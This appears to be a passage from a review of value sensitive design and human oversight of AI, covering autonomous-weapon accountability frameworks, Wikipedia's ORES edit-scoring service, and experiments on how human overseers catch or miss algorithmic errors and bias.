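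### Verdiesen's three layers

Verdiesen considers weapons for which people choose the target criteria in advance and nobody can stop an attack after launch. Engineers and officers usually take control to mean the ability to cause or prevent an outcome directly, which nobody has at that point. Verdiesen concludes that meaningful human control isn't enough and adds oversight by institutions. Her main worry is an accountability gap, in which no person has to answer for what the weapon did.

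Verdiesen's framework has three layers. The technical layer is the weapon itself, with its inputs and effects. The socio-technical layer consists of the people who use it, and the governance layer consists of the institutions that supervise those people. Each layer needs some form of control before, during and after a mission, which gives nine cells. Verdiesen filled them with the instruments that the Dutch armed forces already use for ordinary weapons.

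| | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Mission mandate from the UN or NATO | Targeting process, a cycle of planning and assessing attacks | Evaluation for parliament, sometimes a second one five years later |
| Socio-technical | Rules of engagement, area of responsibility | A forward air controller, who releases the weapon | A report on each use of a weapon, which goes to the public prosecutor |
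| Technical | Setting for the level of control over the weapon | Feedback that steers some guided missiles | Assessment of the damage |

In the middle column, autonomy creates what Verdiesen calls a socio-technical accountability gap. The weapon chooses its own means of reaching its goal, so the air controller can't direct its specific actions. Verdiesen also finds a governance gap, because no independent institution monitors the weapon during the mission. The targeting process covers that period, but the armed forces run it themselves. A military court can try soldiers who broke the rules, but only after the mission.

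The grid also showed that lessons from one mission's final evaluation often fail to reach the next mission's mandate, because a national government writes the evaluation and the UN or NATO writes the mandate. The tax office could have the same problem if one ministry heard the appeals and another set the rules for flags.

Verdiesen revised the framework in response to feedback from academic, military and industry experts, but she didn't test it systematically. The framework is a convincing way to find missing controls, but an organisation could still fill all nine cells with controls that don't work.

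### Checking a weapon from the outside

To close the two gaps, Verdiesen used the Glass Box, an approach Andrea Aler Tubella and colleagues had developed for monitoring AI systems. In its interpretation stage, people draw up a values hierarchy in which every requirement must concern something an outsider can observe, such as where a drone flew or who approved the flight. In the observation stage, people or software check each requirement. Verdiesen added a review stage after the mission, in which those responsible explain any violation to a forum such as a court or an audit committee. The findings should change the norms for the next mission.

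Nobody has to look inside the software. Verdiesen chose this approach because manufacturers often keep their code secret and because the people who must act on a violation may not have the training to read it. The drawback is that overseers can learn that a rule was broken without learning why.

An invented case in the thesis shows what the review stage is for. A weapon may attack a group of three people only if its facial recognition is at least 99% confident that they belong to an opposing force. It attacks, and a later investigation finds that its confidence was 100% for two of them and 97% for the third. The weapon acted as programmed, because somebody had programmed it to use the average, which was exactly 99%. But the people who wrote the rule had meant 99% for each person.

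Averaging the weapon's confidence across a group becomes more dangerous as the group grows. With ten people, the weapon could attack even if its confidence were 100% for nine of them and only 90% for the tenth. Everyone involved may have agreed on the value and the norm, with the mistake made at the last step, which few people were checking. In Verdiesen's example, an outside audit committee finds the error, the manufacturer corrects the software, and a legal review committee assesses the weapon before anyone uses it again.

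### Six options and twelve rankings

For the empirical investigation, Verdiesen wanted to find out which values matter to people when armed forces use such weapons. She used a procedure by the researcher Klara Pigmans, who had tried it at a citizens' summit in Rotterdam in 2017. Participants rank some options, discuss the values at stake, and rank the options again. The aim is for them to understand one another's views, not necessarily to agree.

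The participants read about an armed drone that protects soldiers while they clear a road of explosives. The drone detects movement behind a large rock, 300 metres from the soldiers. The participants then considered six options, which Verdiesen had drawn up and discussed with a second researcher.

| Option | What the drone does | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Recognises weapons aimed at the soldiers and only warns them | 1 | 1 |
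| B | Recognises the weapons and asks permission to attack | 2 | 2 |
| C | Recognises the weapons and attacks automatically | 4 | 5 |
| D | Also identifies all three people, with 99% confidence, as members of an opposing group, and attacks automatically | 5 | 4 |
| E | Makes the same identification, shares it with the commander and asks permission to attack | 3 | 3 |
| F | None of the options is acceptable | 6 | 6 |

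Verdiesen invited 33 experts, and 14 took part in two online sessions. She could use only 12 sets of answers because one person hadn't filled in the first questionnaire in time and another finished the second before the discussion. Going by her percentages, the 12 sets came from four researchers, three people from the Dutch Ministry of Defence, two policymakers, two people from industry and one from a non-governmental organisation.

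Verdiesen combined their rankings with a Borda count, which gives each option points for its place in each person's ranking and adds them up. In her version, a lower total is better. If first place counts as one point and sixth place as six, an option that all 12 people put first scores 12, and one that they all put last scores 72.

A Borda count uses more information than a vote for a single favourite, and it can't rank options in a circle, as majority voting did with the tax office's three improvements. Each of those improvements came first, second and third once, so they would tie at six points each. But the method breaks one of Arrow's conditions, since the order of two options can depend on a third. Suppose three people rank C, D, E and two people rank D, E, C. D wins with the lowest score, 8 points, ahead of C with 9 and E with 13. Without E on the list, C would have won by 7 points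 to 8, even though everyone ranks C and D in the same order as before. Whoever draws up the options can therefore influence the result, even without meaning to.

The panel ranked the options in almost the same order before and after the discussion, preferring the three in which people keep the decision to attack. Only options C and D swapped places, so that after the discussion the panel found an automatic attack slightly more acceptable with facial recognition than without it.

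Verdiesen concludes that discussing values changes what people find acceptable, sometimes without their noticing. Most participants said they hadn't changed their ranking or hadn't meant to. The conclusion rests on one swap, between options C and D, which is weak evidence. If C had been ahead of D by two points, a single participant who moved D from fifth place to second could have reversed them. People also answer the same question a little differently on different days, and no comparison group ranked the options twice without a discussion in between. The discussion may have caused the swap, but it may equally be noise.

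The participants' discussion with one another is more useful to a designer. An expert in computer vision thought 99% confidence was too uncertain to rely on, while military participants took the same figure as a sign of greater reliability. The expert had a point, because if an attack depends on three identifications and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about three in a hundred such attacks would include somebody the software had misidentified. A designer who had asked only the military participants might have put the percentage on the commander's screen and made the commander overconfident.

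Participants also picked the relevant values from a list of 16, choosing safety, meaningful human control, proportionality, accountability, responsibility, predictability, reliability and explainability. When Verdiesen asked what was missing, they named about ten more, including the mental health of the troops and the duty to distinguish fighters from civilians. That duty is a basic principle of the law of war, yet it was absent from a list that a specialist had compiled from earlier research and a pilot study. The omission is a strong example for critics who distrust ready-made lists, though simply asking participants was enough to correct it.

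### The people behind the rock

Nobody on the panel represented civilians who live where such drones fly. Verdiesen acknowledges that she didn't carry out a full stakeholder analysis and kept to the obvious groups: the military, policymakers, industry and non-governmental organisations. Designers using value sensitive design should justify whom they leave out, and she says she didn't add laypeople because they would contribute no further qualitative data.

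This reason is plausible for some questions, such as how far to trust image recognition. It is much weaker for deciding which risks are acceptable, since the people who would bear those risks may see them differently and may know facts that the experts don't. A herder from the area could have told the panel how often people there carry rifles to guard their animals, which matters a great deal in choosing between B and C.

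Option F came last in both rounds, so the panel as a whole didn't think that all the uses were unacceptable. That isn't surprising, because the panel had only one participant from a non-governmental organisation and none from a place where drones attack people. A different panel might have put F first.

Verdiesen sent the results to four other experts for validation. Two replied, and both said they could use the results in their work. Their answers are some evidence that the exercise is useful to specialists, but not that a broader group would rank the options the same way. Verdiesen concedes that the procedure didn't achieve its original aim. Participants gained some insight into one another's perspectives, but she doesn't think such a discussion can produce mutual understanding between supporters and opponents of these weapons.

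### A simulated flight

For the technical investigation, Verdiesen switched from an armed drone to an unarmed one that gathers intelligence, because some of her fellow researchers weren't comfortable working on a weapon. The researchers' own values thus shaped the design, and Verdiesen acknowledges this in the thesis, as Borning and Muller would want.

The drone had to follow three rules:

- stay inside the area of operation;
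- keep out of a restricted zone;
- avoid a place where an enemy could interfere with its electronics.

Verdiesen modelled the paperwork and checks around a drone flight, but did not fly a drone. She used Coloured Petri Nets, a modelling language in which tokens move from one state to the next when certain conditions hold. Before the flight, the simulated planners check that they have a map and acceptable weather, and then that they know the boundaries for each rule. They then calculate a route and ask for approval. If something is missing, the process loops back until someone supplies it. After the flight, people compare the route with the three rules and enter any violation in a report, which can change the plan for the next mission.

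Verdiesen's simulation is a proof of concept, which she calls a toy example. It demonstrates that people can oversee a drone they don't understand if the rules concern things they can see. Both gaps in her framework concern what happens during a mission, but the simulation covers only the time before and after, when the armed forces already had controls of their own. Nobody in the simulation watches the drone while it flies, because Verdiesen assumed that communication would be impossible, and she leaves monitoring in flight to future work.

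### Where the chain breaks

The three flight rules came from existing practice at the Dutch Ministry of Defence. The panel's deliberation did not affect the rules or the simulation. Verdiesen writes that she did not translate the panel's values into norms, although she is convinced that someone could.

Verdiesen's thesis is a problem for the claim that value sensitive design integrates its three investigations. It contains all three, and her conceptual work shaped her simulation, which took its structure from the Glass Box, but her empirical work did not influence either. In the cookie project, the team's trials changed its definition of informed consent, which is the kind of connection that gives the method its point.

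The rules she used are also among the easiest to check. A restricted zone is a set of coordinates, so a drone is either inside or outside it. Proportionality, which the panel thought relevant, requires someone to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. We therefore learn little from the simulation about the hardest part of the Glass Box, which is turning a value like proportionality into something an observer can check.

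Some of the panel's views would have been easier to use. The panel preferred that drones ask permission rather than attack automatically, which suggests the norm that a drone may not attack without a commander's approval. An observer could check this by comparing the time of approval with the time of launch. Writing the norm down would also have exposed a conflict, because a drone that can't communicate can't ask for permission. If armed drones lose contact as the simulation assumes, options B and E, the panel's second and third choices, are impossible. Connecting the two halves of the project would have shown the designers that they would then need to protect the radio link or forbid attacks whenever it fails.

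Other work on defence is also at an early stage. Boshuijzen-van Burken presents a discussion of Verdiesen's research and similar proposals as a primer for bringing value sensitive design into how armed forces design and buy autonomous systems.

### Wikipedia's edit-scoring system

Volunteers on Wikipedia have overseen AI systems in daily use for years. The Objective Revision Evaluation Service, or ORES, is a machine-learning service that went online in 2015 and predicts whether an edit is damaging. Programmers build its scores into tools that volunteers use to decide which edits to inspect and perhaps undo. By 2020, ORES supported 42 language editions.

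Smith, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping Community in the Loop*, interviewed 16 people about what they wanted from ORES. Five worked for or had been interns at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, seven were editors, two were volunteer developers and two were outside researchers. The researchers expected these groups to want different things and were surprised to find no obvious conflict between them. All wanted ORES to:

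- reduce the work of maintaining the encyclopedia;
- leave the final decision to people;
- fit the different ways in which people work;
- encourage newcomers and under-represented groups;
- help establish which people and algorithms the community can trust.

The sample may partly explain this harmony. Only one of the seven editors was a real newcomer, with about 300 edits, and Smith and colleagues admit that newcomers are hard to recruit. Yet newcomers have the most to lose, because earlier quality-control tools had undone so many beginners' first edits that many of them left. The study also lacked the views of people who had left in anger several years earlier.

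Aaron Halfaker, who created ORES, was both an interviewee and an author of the paper. His colleagues kept him out of the analysis and the writing of the results, and they posted a draft on a Wikipedia forum for comment. These were sensible precautions, though he still helped to frame the study and recruit participants.

The conflicts that did appear were between values. Halfaker wanted ORES to encourage experiments, so he made it easy for anyone to build on. A developer then used it for Patrobot, a program that automatically undid edits on Spanish Wikipedia whenever ORES rated them more likely than not to be vandalism. Patrobot was wrong about 75% of the time, but it ran for weeks and the community had no way to turn it off.

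A model can help volunteers even if most of its flags are wrong. In a hypothetical example, suppose that 30 of 1,000 edits are damaging, and that ORES flags 24 of them along with 72 good edits. Its recall, the share of damaging edits that it catches, is 24 out of 30, or 80%. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 24 out of 96, or 25%. A volunteer can find most of the damaging edits by reading 96 edits instead of 1,000, but a program that acts on every flag would wrongly treat the people who made the 72 good edits as vandals.

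The editors were happy for ORES to flag too much as long as people checked the flags, but they wanted more caution in fully automatic tools. The tax office could use the same reasoning to set its threshold, but only if its officers actually check the flags. If they confirm every flag, the system is in effect fully automatic, like Patrobot.

Patrobot violated all five of the shared values, but Halfaker didn't want to restrict who may use ORES, since the same openness had let others build good tools. Smith and colleagues recommend that designers balance experimentation against the community's norms, but this doesn't resolve the conflict. Their more specific advice, which is easier to use, is that people should be able to monitor a system continually after launch, choose its thresholds, tell whether a person or an algorithm acted, and contest the result.

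They also found that a tool can limit what its overseers do. Huggle, a program that shows volunteers suspicious edits one after another, had no button for editing the page. Volunteers could undo an almost good edit with one click but had to leave the program to repair it, so many undid such edits even though they wanted to improve the article. A tax officer would face the same problem if she needed only a missing receipt but her screen offered only "open inquiry" and "dismiss".

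The study is an empirical investigation that ends with recommendations for a redesign, which others would have to implement in software. It is still stronger evidence than Verdiesen's about what overseers need, because its participants described work they did every week.

### A recruitment tool that reached its users

In *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2018) adapted value sensitive design to algorithms and took a Wikipedia project from first questions to deployment. Their method has five steps: understand the stakeholders, build prototypes, agree with the community on how to work together, deploy and refine the algorithms, and evaluate them. The evaluation covers the system's accuracy, whether people accept it, and how it affects the community.

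The team applied the method to recruitment for WikiProjects, groups of volunteers who look after a subject such as military history. An algorithm would suggest newcomers for a group to invite. The team posted questions on the discussion pages of 23 active projects, and 59 members of 17 projects replied. It relied on earlier research for the newcomers' perspective, so newcomers had less of a voice at this stage than the project members who would use the algorithm.

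Zhu and colleagues addressed two conflicts. Organisers preferred experienced editors, who are productive at once, whereas Wikipedia as a whole needs to keep its beginners. The team therefore ranked experienced and inexperienced newcomers separately, so that experienced editors couldn't crowd out beginners. Organisers also judged newcomers by their interest in the subject, although research suggested that those with personal ties to members did well too. The team therefore built four algorithms, two based on interests and two on relationships, and let organisers see suggestions from each.

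The team also relied on the organisers' objections to decide how much to automate. The software could have sent the invitations itself, but organisers wanted to send them personally, and one complained about the idea to "coldly spam invites by algorithm". The team dropped full automation, following a rule much like value dams and flows.

The team then sent out four batches of suggestions over six months. After the first batch, organisers pointed out that some suggested people had been blocked or warned for vandalism, so the team filtered them out. It also rewrote the explanations, which had cited research that organisers didn't find helpful, and temporarily withdrew two algorithms that confused them. After the second batch, it required stronger evidence of interest, such as five recent edits on the subject instead of one. Cociancig and Heuer found this kind of repetition to be rare in studies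 of AI systems.

In all, 16 organisers received 385 suggestions and sent 100 invitations. They invited experienced and inexperienced newcomers at almost the same rate, 34% and 32%, so the separate rankings seem to have protected beginners as intended. They also used their own judgement, turning down most suggestions, including 35% of the people they had given the highest rating. The organisers were volunteers who had chosen to use the tool and had no case targets, so tax officers might behave differently.

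Zhu and colleagues also compared the invited newcomers with other groups, including suitable editors who received no invitation. Experienced newcomers became significantly more active in a project after an organiser invited them. Organisers chose whom to invite, so part of this difference may reflect their ability to spot promising people. GroupLens, the team's research lab, was modest about the method in its summary, *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design* (2018), writing that the paper may at certain points offer "more questions than answers".

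### Toolkits for people who build AI

Few teams can spend nine months on a project like this, so some researchers have tried to put the method into toolkits, such as decks of cards or websites that prompt developers to think about values.

Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits*, tested two responsible AI toolkits, a website from Nokia and a deck of cards from MIT called AI Blindspots. They began with 63 toolkits. Of the 21 that were meant for technical staff and didn't come from regulators, only six showed signs of recent use, such as appearing on practitioners' lists. These signs are rough, but they suggest that many toolkits go unused.

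Seventeen early-career AI researchers, most of them master's students, tried the two toolkits in four online workshops of two and a half hours. In one exercise they matched Nokia's cards to the values listed in value sensitive design. Sadek and colleagues report that these values align closely with those behind responsible-AI toolkits, such as fairness and accountability. They also found that worked examples helped participants learn and that open-ended questions encouraged them to work together. From this they drew six guidelines for toolkit designers.

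Because the two sets of values match, a team that already uses a responsible-AI checklist needn't start again. But agreement among AI researchers about what a card means doesn't show that the people affected by an AI system would agree. The workshops also measured what participants thought of the toolkits, not what they later built. Two of the authors worked at Nokia's research laboratory, and the team removed the makers' names from its copy of the Nokia toolkit before showing it to participants.

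In *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit*, Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues (2026) describe a set of 24 cards that designers place next to one another to bring out conflicts between values and possible harms. Fourteen cards concern values that a product should enable, and ten concern values that it should safeguard, a division based on Umbrello and van de Poel's distinction between promoting and respecting values. Thirty designers tried the first version, a separate website. They liked its content but didn't want to leave their usual software to use it, so the team moved it into FigJam, an online whiteboard where many designers already work. The team then studied 12 designers closely as they used it, and found that coming across a possible harm early led them to rethink the problem they were trying to solve.

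That lesson is useful to the tax office, whose staff are more likely to follow a checklist in their case software than one in a binder. It is not yet known whether designers who rethink a problem on a whiteboard go on to ship a safer product.

### What a comparison would add

These projects show that a team can get soldiers and campaigners to rank the same options, or change an algorithm because volunteers dislike it. None of them compared oversight designed with and without value sensitive design, so they can't establish that the method improved it. Zhu and colleagues did have comparison groups, but used them to test the effect of invitations, not to compare their tool with one built by ordinary methods.

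Suppose the tax office adopts the method, and the number of honest taxpayers it investigates falls from 500 a year to 400. A report on the project would probably describe this as a success, even if most of the fall had another cause. For example, employers might have begun to send more accurate wage records that year. If the number also fell from 500 to 420 at similar offices that hadn't adopted the method, the method could account for about 20 of the fall of 100. Even that estimate may be too high if the office volunteered for the project because its managers were unusually careful.

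A fair test of value sensitive design would randomly assign some offices to use the method and give the others the same money and time for an ordinary redesign. Without that comparison, any improvement in oversight might come only from the extra attention. Such a test would be expensive, but published cases are a poor substitute because researchers have less reason to write up projects they abandoned halfway.

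Testing single steps would cost much less. Verdiesen could have asked half of her experts to rank the six options twice without discussion, to see whether C and D swapped places anyway. The tax office could give a randomly chosen half of its officers the redesigned screen, plant some wrong flags among the real ones, and count how many of the planted flags each half rejects.

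## Experiments and workplace studies of human overseers

When a tax office plants wrong flags among the real ones, officers may confirm them because they lack the time or information to catch them, or because they put their own values ahead of the office's. Suppose the office has forbidden its staff to select taxpayers for their nationality. One officer wants to enforce the ban, but she has forty seconds for each flag and her screen doesn't show the model's reasons. A colleague has plenty of time and understands the ban, but he thinks immigrants deserve closer scrutiny, so he guesses who is an immigrant from their names and confirms flags that he would reject for anyone else. More time and authority would help the first officer but would give her colleague more opportunities to discriminate.

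Officers can also substitute their own rule out of kindness, for example by quietly dropping every flag on a struggling shopkeeper, even though nobody agreed to that rule. To find out whether its officers are hurried or biased, the office could show them pairs of flags that differ only in the taxpayer's name. A hurried officer would miss errors under both names, while a biased one would miss them mostly under foreign names.

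### Early experiments with risk scores

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to estimate the risk of releasing defendants before trial. Some of them also saw a model's risk score. Even with the score, participants predicted less accurately than the model alone, and they were poor judges of both their own accuracy and the model's. Green and Chen also found that the scores led people to predict higher risk for black defendants and lower risk for white ones. An auditor who tested only the model would have missed this effect, because it came from how people used the score.

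The experiment shows that putting a person between a model and a decision can add unfairness. Its participants were online workers, not judges, so it can't show how often this happens in court.

In a later experiment, described in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2020), Green and Chen studied decisions rather than predictions. Officials usually have to balance risk against other goals, such as a defendant's liberty. Green and Chen were concerned that a risk score would make people more attentive to risk at the expense of those goals, and they found that scores can change how people decide. A tax officer, for example, might open an inquiry into a confused pensioner she would once have telephoned, because her screen shows a large red number. She still understands and accepts the office's values, but the screen's design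 has made one of them harder to ignore.

### Professionals with fair and discriminatory advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a more recent experiment from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The experiment tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

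The researchers first needed applicants whose performance they could measure. In February 2023, 528 members of the public did sums for five minutes to simulate a job. They also played a trust game to simulate a loan. Each received about €4.30 in experimental money, which was then tripled, and chose how much to give back. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, and they favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

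That summer, each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either alone or with advice from one of the models. They earned more if the person they chose did well. The team told those who got advice which kind of model it came from, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

| Advice | Professionals | Effect on gender | Effect on nationality |
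|---|---|---|---|
| None | 460 | Choices favoured women | Choices favoured Germans |
| Fair model | 474 | The bias against men disappeared | The bias remained |
| Generic model | 477 | Choices favoured men | Choices favoured Germans |

The warning seems to have done little, since the professionals followed the discriminatory advice as readily as the fair advice. They didn't follow either very closely. Even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. But weak advice can still do harm when many people receive it. The generic group made 5,724 choices, so a shift of five percentage points would change about 286 of them.

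The professionals had also stated beforehand which kinds of applicant they favoured, and those preferences influenced their choices about equally with the fair model, the generic model or no model. This relieves the worry that prejudiced people would use a fair model as a baseline from which to discriminate more precisely. But the fair model didn't make anyone less prejudiced. Gender and nationality still influenced the professionals' choices, even though designers had removed both from the model's advice.

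Removing the two inputs to make the lending model fairer reduced its accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5%. The team had no separate set of applicants for a final test, so both figures may be too high, but designers who impose such a constraint should expect to lose some accuracy.

The experiment was less like oversight than its title suggests. The team paid the professionals to find good performers and did not ask them to prevent discrimination. The professionals also made every choice themselves, with advice from the model. Kevin Baum and Johann Laux distinguish a person "in the loop", without whom the process produces no decision, from a person "on the loop", who stands outside the process and can correct it. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) explain in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* that only the second role counts as oversight on this account. An official who must approve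 everything is part of the process, and if she approves by routine she oversees nothing. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the tax officer with her flags, whom many organisations would call their human oversight, but poor evidence about auditors who review a system from outside.

Afterwards, 13 of the professionals joined interviews and workshops. They saw themselves as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines, even when those conflicted with their own view of fairness. At the tax office, an officer who puts case targets ahead of equal treatment may be following the office's real priorities rather than her own, in which case replacing her wouldn't change much.

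The professionals also believed that they judged individual circumstances better than AI. Researchers at HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, similarly concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. The experiment couldn't test the professionals' belief, because it described each applicant by only six attributes.

In a University of Washington experiment on hiring, people's choices also reflected a model's bias, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Bias fell by 13% when participants began with an implicit association test, which is meant to reveal unconscious prejudice. A short test is easy to give, but a 13% reduction won't protect applicants by itself, and the effect may fade after a few weeks on the job.

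### Measuring whether overseers catch errors

Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding meanings of effective oversight: people take over when the AI fails, they detect its errors and decide whether to override it, or they work with it so well that together they outperform either alone. The officers who review flags are supposed to do at least the second.

Counting the planted errors that officers reject isn't enough to measure this. Suppose the office mixes 100 wrong flags with 900 sound ones and gives them all to two officers.

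| | Wrong flags rejected | Sound flags rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60 of 100 (60%) | 180 of 900 (20%) |
| Boris | 80 of 100 (80%) | 360 of 900 (40%) |

Boris catches more errors than Anna because he rejects flags more readily, but he is no better at telling wrong flags from sound ones. Psychologists measure this ability with signal detection theory. They convert the rates at which a reviewer rejects wrong flags and sound flags into positions on the normal curve, then subtract the second from the first to get a measure of discrimination called d′. This is 0.25 − (−0.84) for Anna and 0.84 − (−0.25) for Boris, or about 1.1 for both.

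A redesigned screen that made every officer like Anna work like Boris would spare 20 more honest taxpayers an inquiry, but officers would also drop 180 more sound flags. An office that counted only planted errors would judge the redesign a success. Whether it is a good trade depends on how the office weighs needless inquiries against unpaid tax. The office should decide that before training anyone, or each officer will decide it individually.

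Planted errors also require someone to know the right answer. This is easy when a flag rests on a misread number, but harder when the flag may be unfair. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) asks whether an overseer at the organisation using a system would be bound by the provider's interpretation of fairness. An officer who thinks flags should be equally reliable in every group will reject some that a provider committed to equal risk considers correct. Without an agreed standard, nobody can say whether she has caught an error or replaced the provider's standard with her own. The paper concludes that expert testimony is currently the only viable way to prove that automation bias has affected a decision.

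### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green draws a political conclusion from this kind of evidence in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He examined 41 such policies and argues that people can't reliably do the oversight the policies require, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them. Suppose critics call the tax office's model unfair. The office replies that an officer reviews every flag, the critics relent, and the model goes into use. If it later harms someone, the office and the contractor can blame the officer.

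Green would require an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that its overseers can do what it expects of them. The public could then review that justification.

Green's argument can hold even when oversight helps. Suppose the model alone would send 500 honest taxpayers a year into needless inquiries, and the officers reduce that to 400. Oversight prevents 100 needless inquiries, but if the office could adopt the model only because it promised oversight, that promise also made the other 400 possible. Whether taxpayers are worse off depends on what the office would have done otherwise. If officers choosing returns by hand would have sent 300 honest taxpayers into inquiries, the model with oversight is worse. If they would have sent 600, it is better, and Green's objection is much weaker in this case.

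Researchers have documented operators who caught automated errors, so the claim that people can't oversee AI systems is too broad if it covers every kind of system. It fits best where a few people must judge very many cases. In 2025 Green gave the example of Gmail's spam protection, whose human overseers work to a tight schedule.

### Four conditions

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that critics and supporters of human oversight have debated it without a clear idea of what makes it effective. It proposes that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions.

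| Condition | What it requires | How a tax officer might lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An available action that would make a real difference | Her manager reinstates the flags she rejects |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and of how to reduce it | Her screen shows a score without reasons |
| Self-control | The ability to decide on an action and carry it out | Her attention drifts after hours of near-identical flags |
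| Fitting intentions | Wanting to reduce risks, with due regard for other interests | She cares only about closing cases |

An overseer needs power, knowledge and self-control to enforce the value the office is meant to protect, but one without fitting intentions may replace that value with another. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. He is dangerous because he has the power and knowledge to do this.

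In their account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. If the blamed officer's manager reinstates every flag she rejects, she isn't morally responsible for the resulting inquiries, regardless of her job description. Responsibility can also be shared, so when both she and the office could have prevented an inquiry, neither can escape blame by pointing to the other.

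The four conditions are a weaker reply to Green than they might seem. An officer needs "sufficient" knowledge and intentions that "fit" her role, and Sterz and colleagues leave these words vague on purpose because different settings require different amounts. But if "sufficient" means enough to reduce the risk, no experiment could ever find an officer who met the conditions and failed to reduce it. Green could accept all four and answer that real overseers rarely meet them. The conditions are more useful for diagnosis, because they give the office a list of things to check when its officers miss planted errors.

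Sterz and colleagues find that Article 14 of the AI Act covers overseers' power and knowledge fairly well, for example by calling for a way to stop the system, but contains little about their intentions. It therefore does more to help an officer who is hurried than to address the bias of one who is prejudiced. Which intentions are fitting depends on the officer's role, so an employer who never specifies which conception of fairness the role serves has little reason to complain if an officer uses her own.

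### Asking overseers what they need

Experiments with planted errors can show that overseers fail, but they often don't show why. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) let people try the work and then design a better screen for it. Four groups of three people from psychology and computer science checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer.

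Many participants tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline grades. Some focused on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which does not help students with messy handwriting. Faas and colleagues identified four needs from the discussions: a clear role, insight into how the AI decides, a meaningful contribution, and exchange with other overseers and the AI. They combined these with research on job design to produce twelve considerations for designers.

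Workshops like these are good at uncovering needs an engineer wouldn't think of. They can't show that meeting those needs makes overseers more accurate, because participants drew their improved screens on paper and didn't use them to grade.

### Moral exercises

A better interface will not change an overseer's intentions. In *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025) try to cultivate moral judgement directly, with a method inspired by how early monastic communities made decisions. They ran three pilots between June and December 2024, with a company, a group of academic researchers and a group of students.

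Participants read about an AI application close to their own experience. Each wrote down possible risks, chose the most important one, and then did the same for recommendations. The worksheets had room for only a few hundred characters. Participants then sat in a circle and read out what they had written without explaining or defending it, while the others wrote it down as faithfully as they could. Finally, each participant picked a recommendation that someone else had made.

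The format is attractive for the tax office, where junior officers might be constantly interrupted in ordinary meetings. Crafa and Scantamburlo moderated the pilot sessions themselves and present them as a preliminary test of whether the exercises are feasible. The pilots didn't measure whether anyone oversaw a system better afterwards.

Crafa and Scantamburlo want people to treat rules as models that need interpretation, and they value the discretion to recognise exceptions. That discretion also carries a risk. An officer with good judgement will use it to spot a flag that is technically correct but absurd, while a prejudiced officer will use it to find exceptions for people he likes. Moral exercises may therefore suit goals, where officers have to weigh one thing against another, better than constraints such as the ban on selecting by nationality.

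### Eight tutors over three months

Faas and colleagues (2026) followed overseers at work for longer than a workshop or online experiment allows. Eight tutors on a university statistics course reviewed anonymised conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant, commenting on at least five each week. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave out four questionnaires.

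The tutors had enough freedom and found the workload manageable, but they were bothered by the repetition, their distance from the students, and not knowing whether their comments made any difference. One complained that the work was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". The comments in fact changed nothing about the assistant for the first two months, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality before letting them affect students. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the tutors had knowledge but very little causal power.

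The tutors also lacked a shared standard. One noticed that he had treated something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. Others made up their own guidelines. The tutors were substituting their own values for the course's because nobody had told them clearly what the assistant was supposed to do, not out of prejudice or defiance. A tax office whose officers make inconsistent judgments should check whether its instructions are clear before questioning their motives.

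In week nine the researchers changed the interface so that tutors could filter conversations, save them for later, share them with one another, message students and receive feedback on their own comments. The researchers also used the tutors' comments to rewrite the assistant's instructions, mainly so that it would explain less context and reveal less in its hints.

Tutors liked the filter, which let them choose more interesting conversations, and the sharing page gave them a sense of community. In the questionnaires, all but one reported a greater sense of mastery than before. But they still couldn't tell whether particular comments had any effect. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can make up for the lack of a link between an overseer's action and the system's behaviour.

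The study had eight tutors and no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the new features from that of practice or the approaching end of term. It also measured how the tutors experienced the work, but not how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught. The filter may have improved their experience while causing them to catch fewer mistakes. If everyone picks lively conversations, nobody reads the dull ones, where a student may have accepted a wrong formula without comment. The office could let officers choose most of their cases and assign the rest at random.

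### Features worth building in

The best-supported change is to have overseers form a view before they see the system's output. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case for themselves seems to partly reduce the influence of the system's answer, although people like systems less when they require this. At the tax office, hiding the score isn't quite enough, because an officer knows that the model flagged any return she receives. The office could mix in returns that the model didn't flag and ask for her opinion before revealing which ones were flagged. This would take some time, but it would also show what the model misses.

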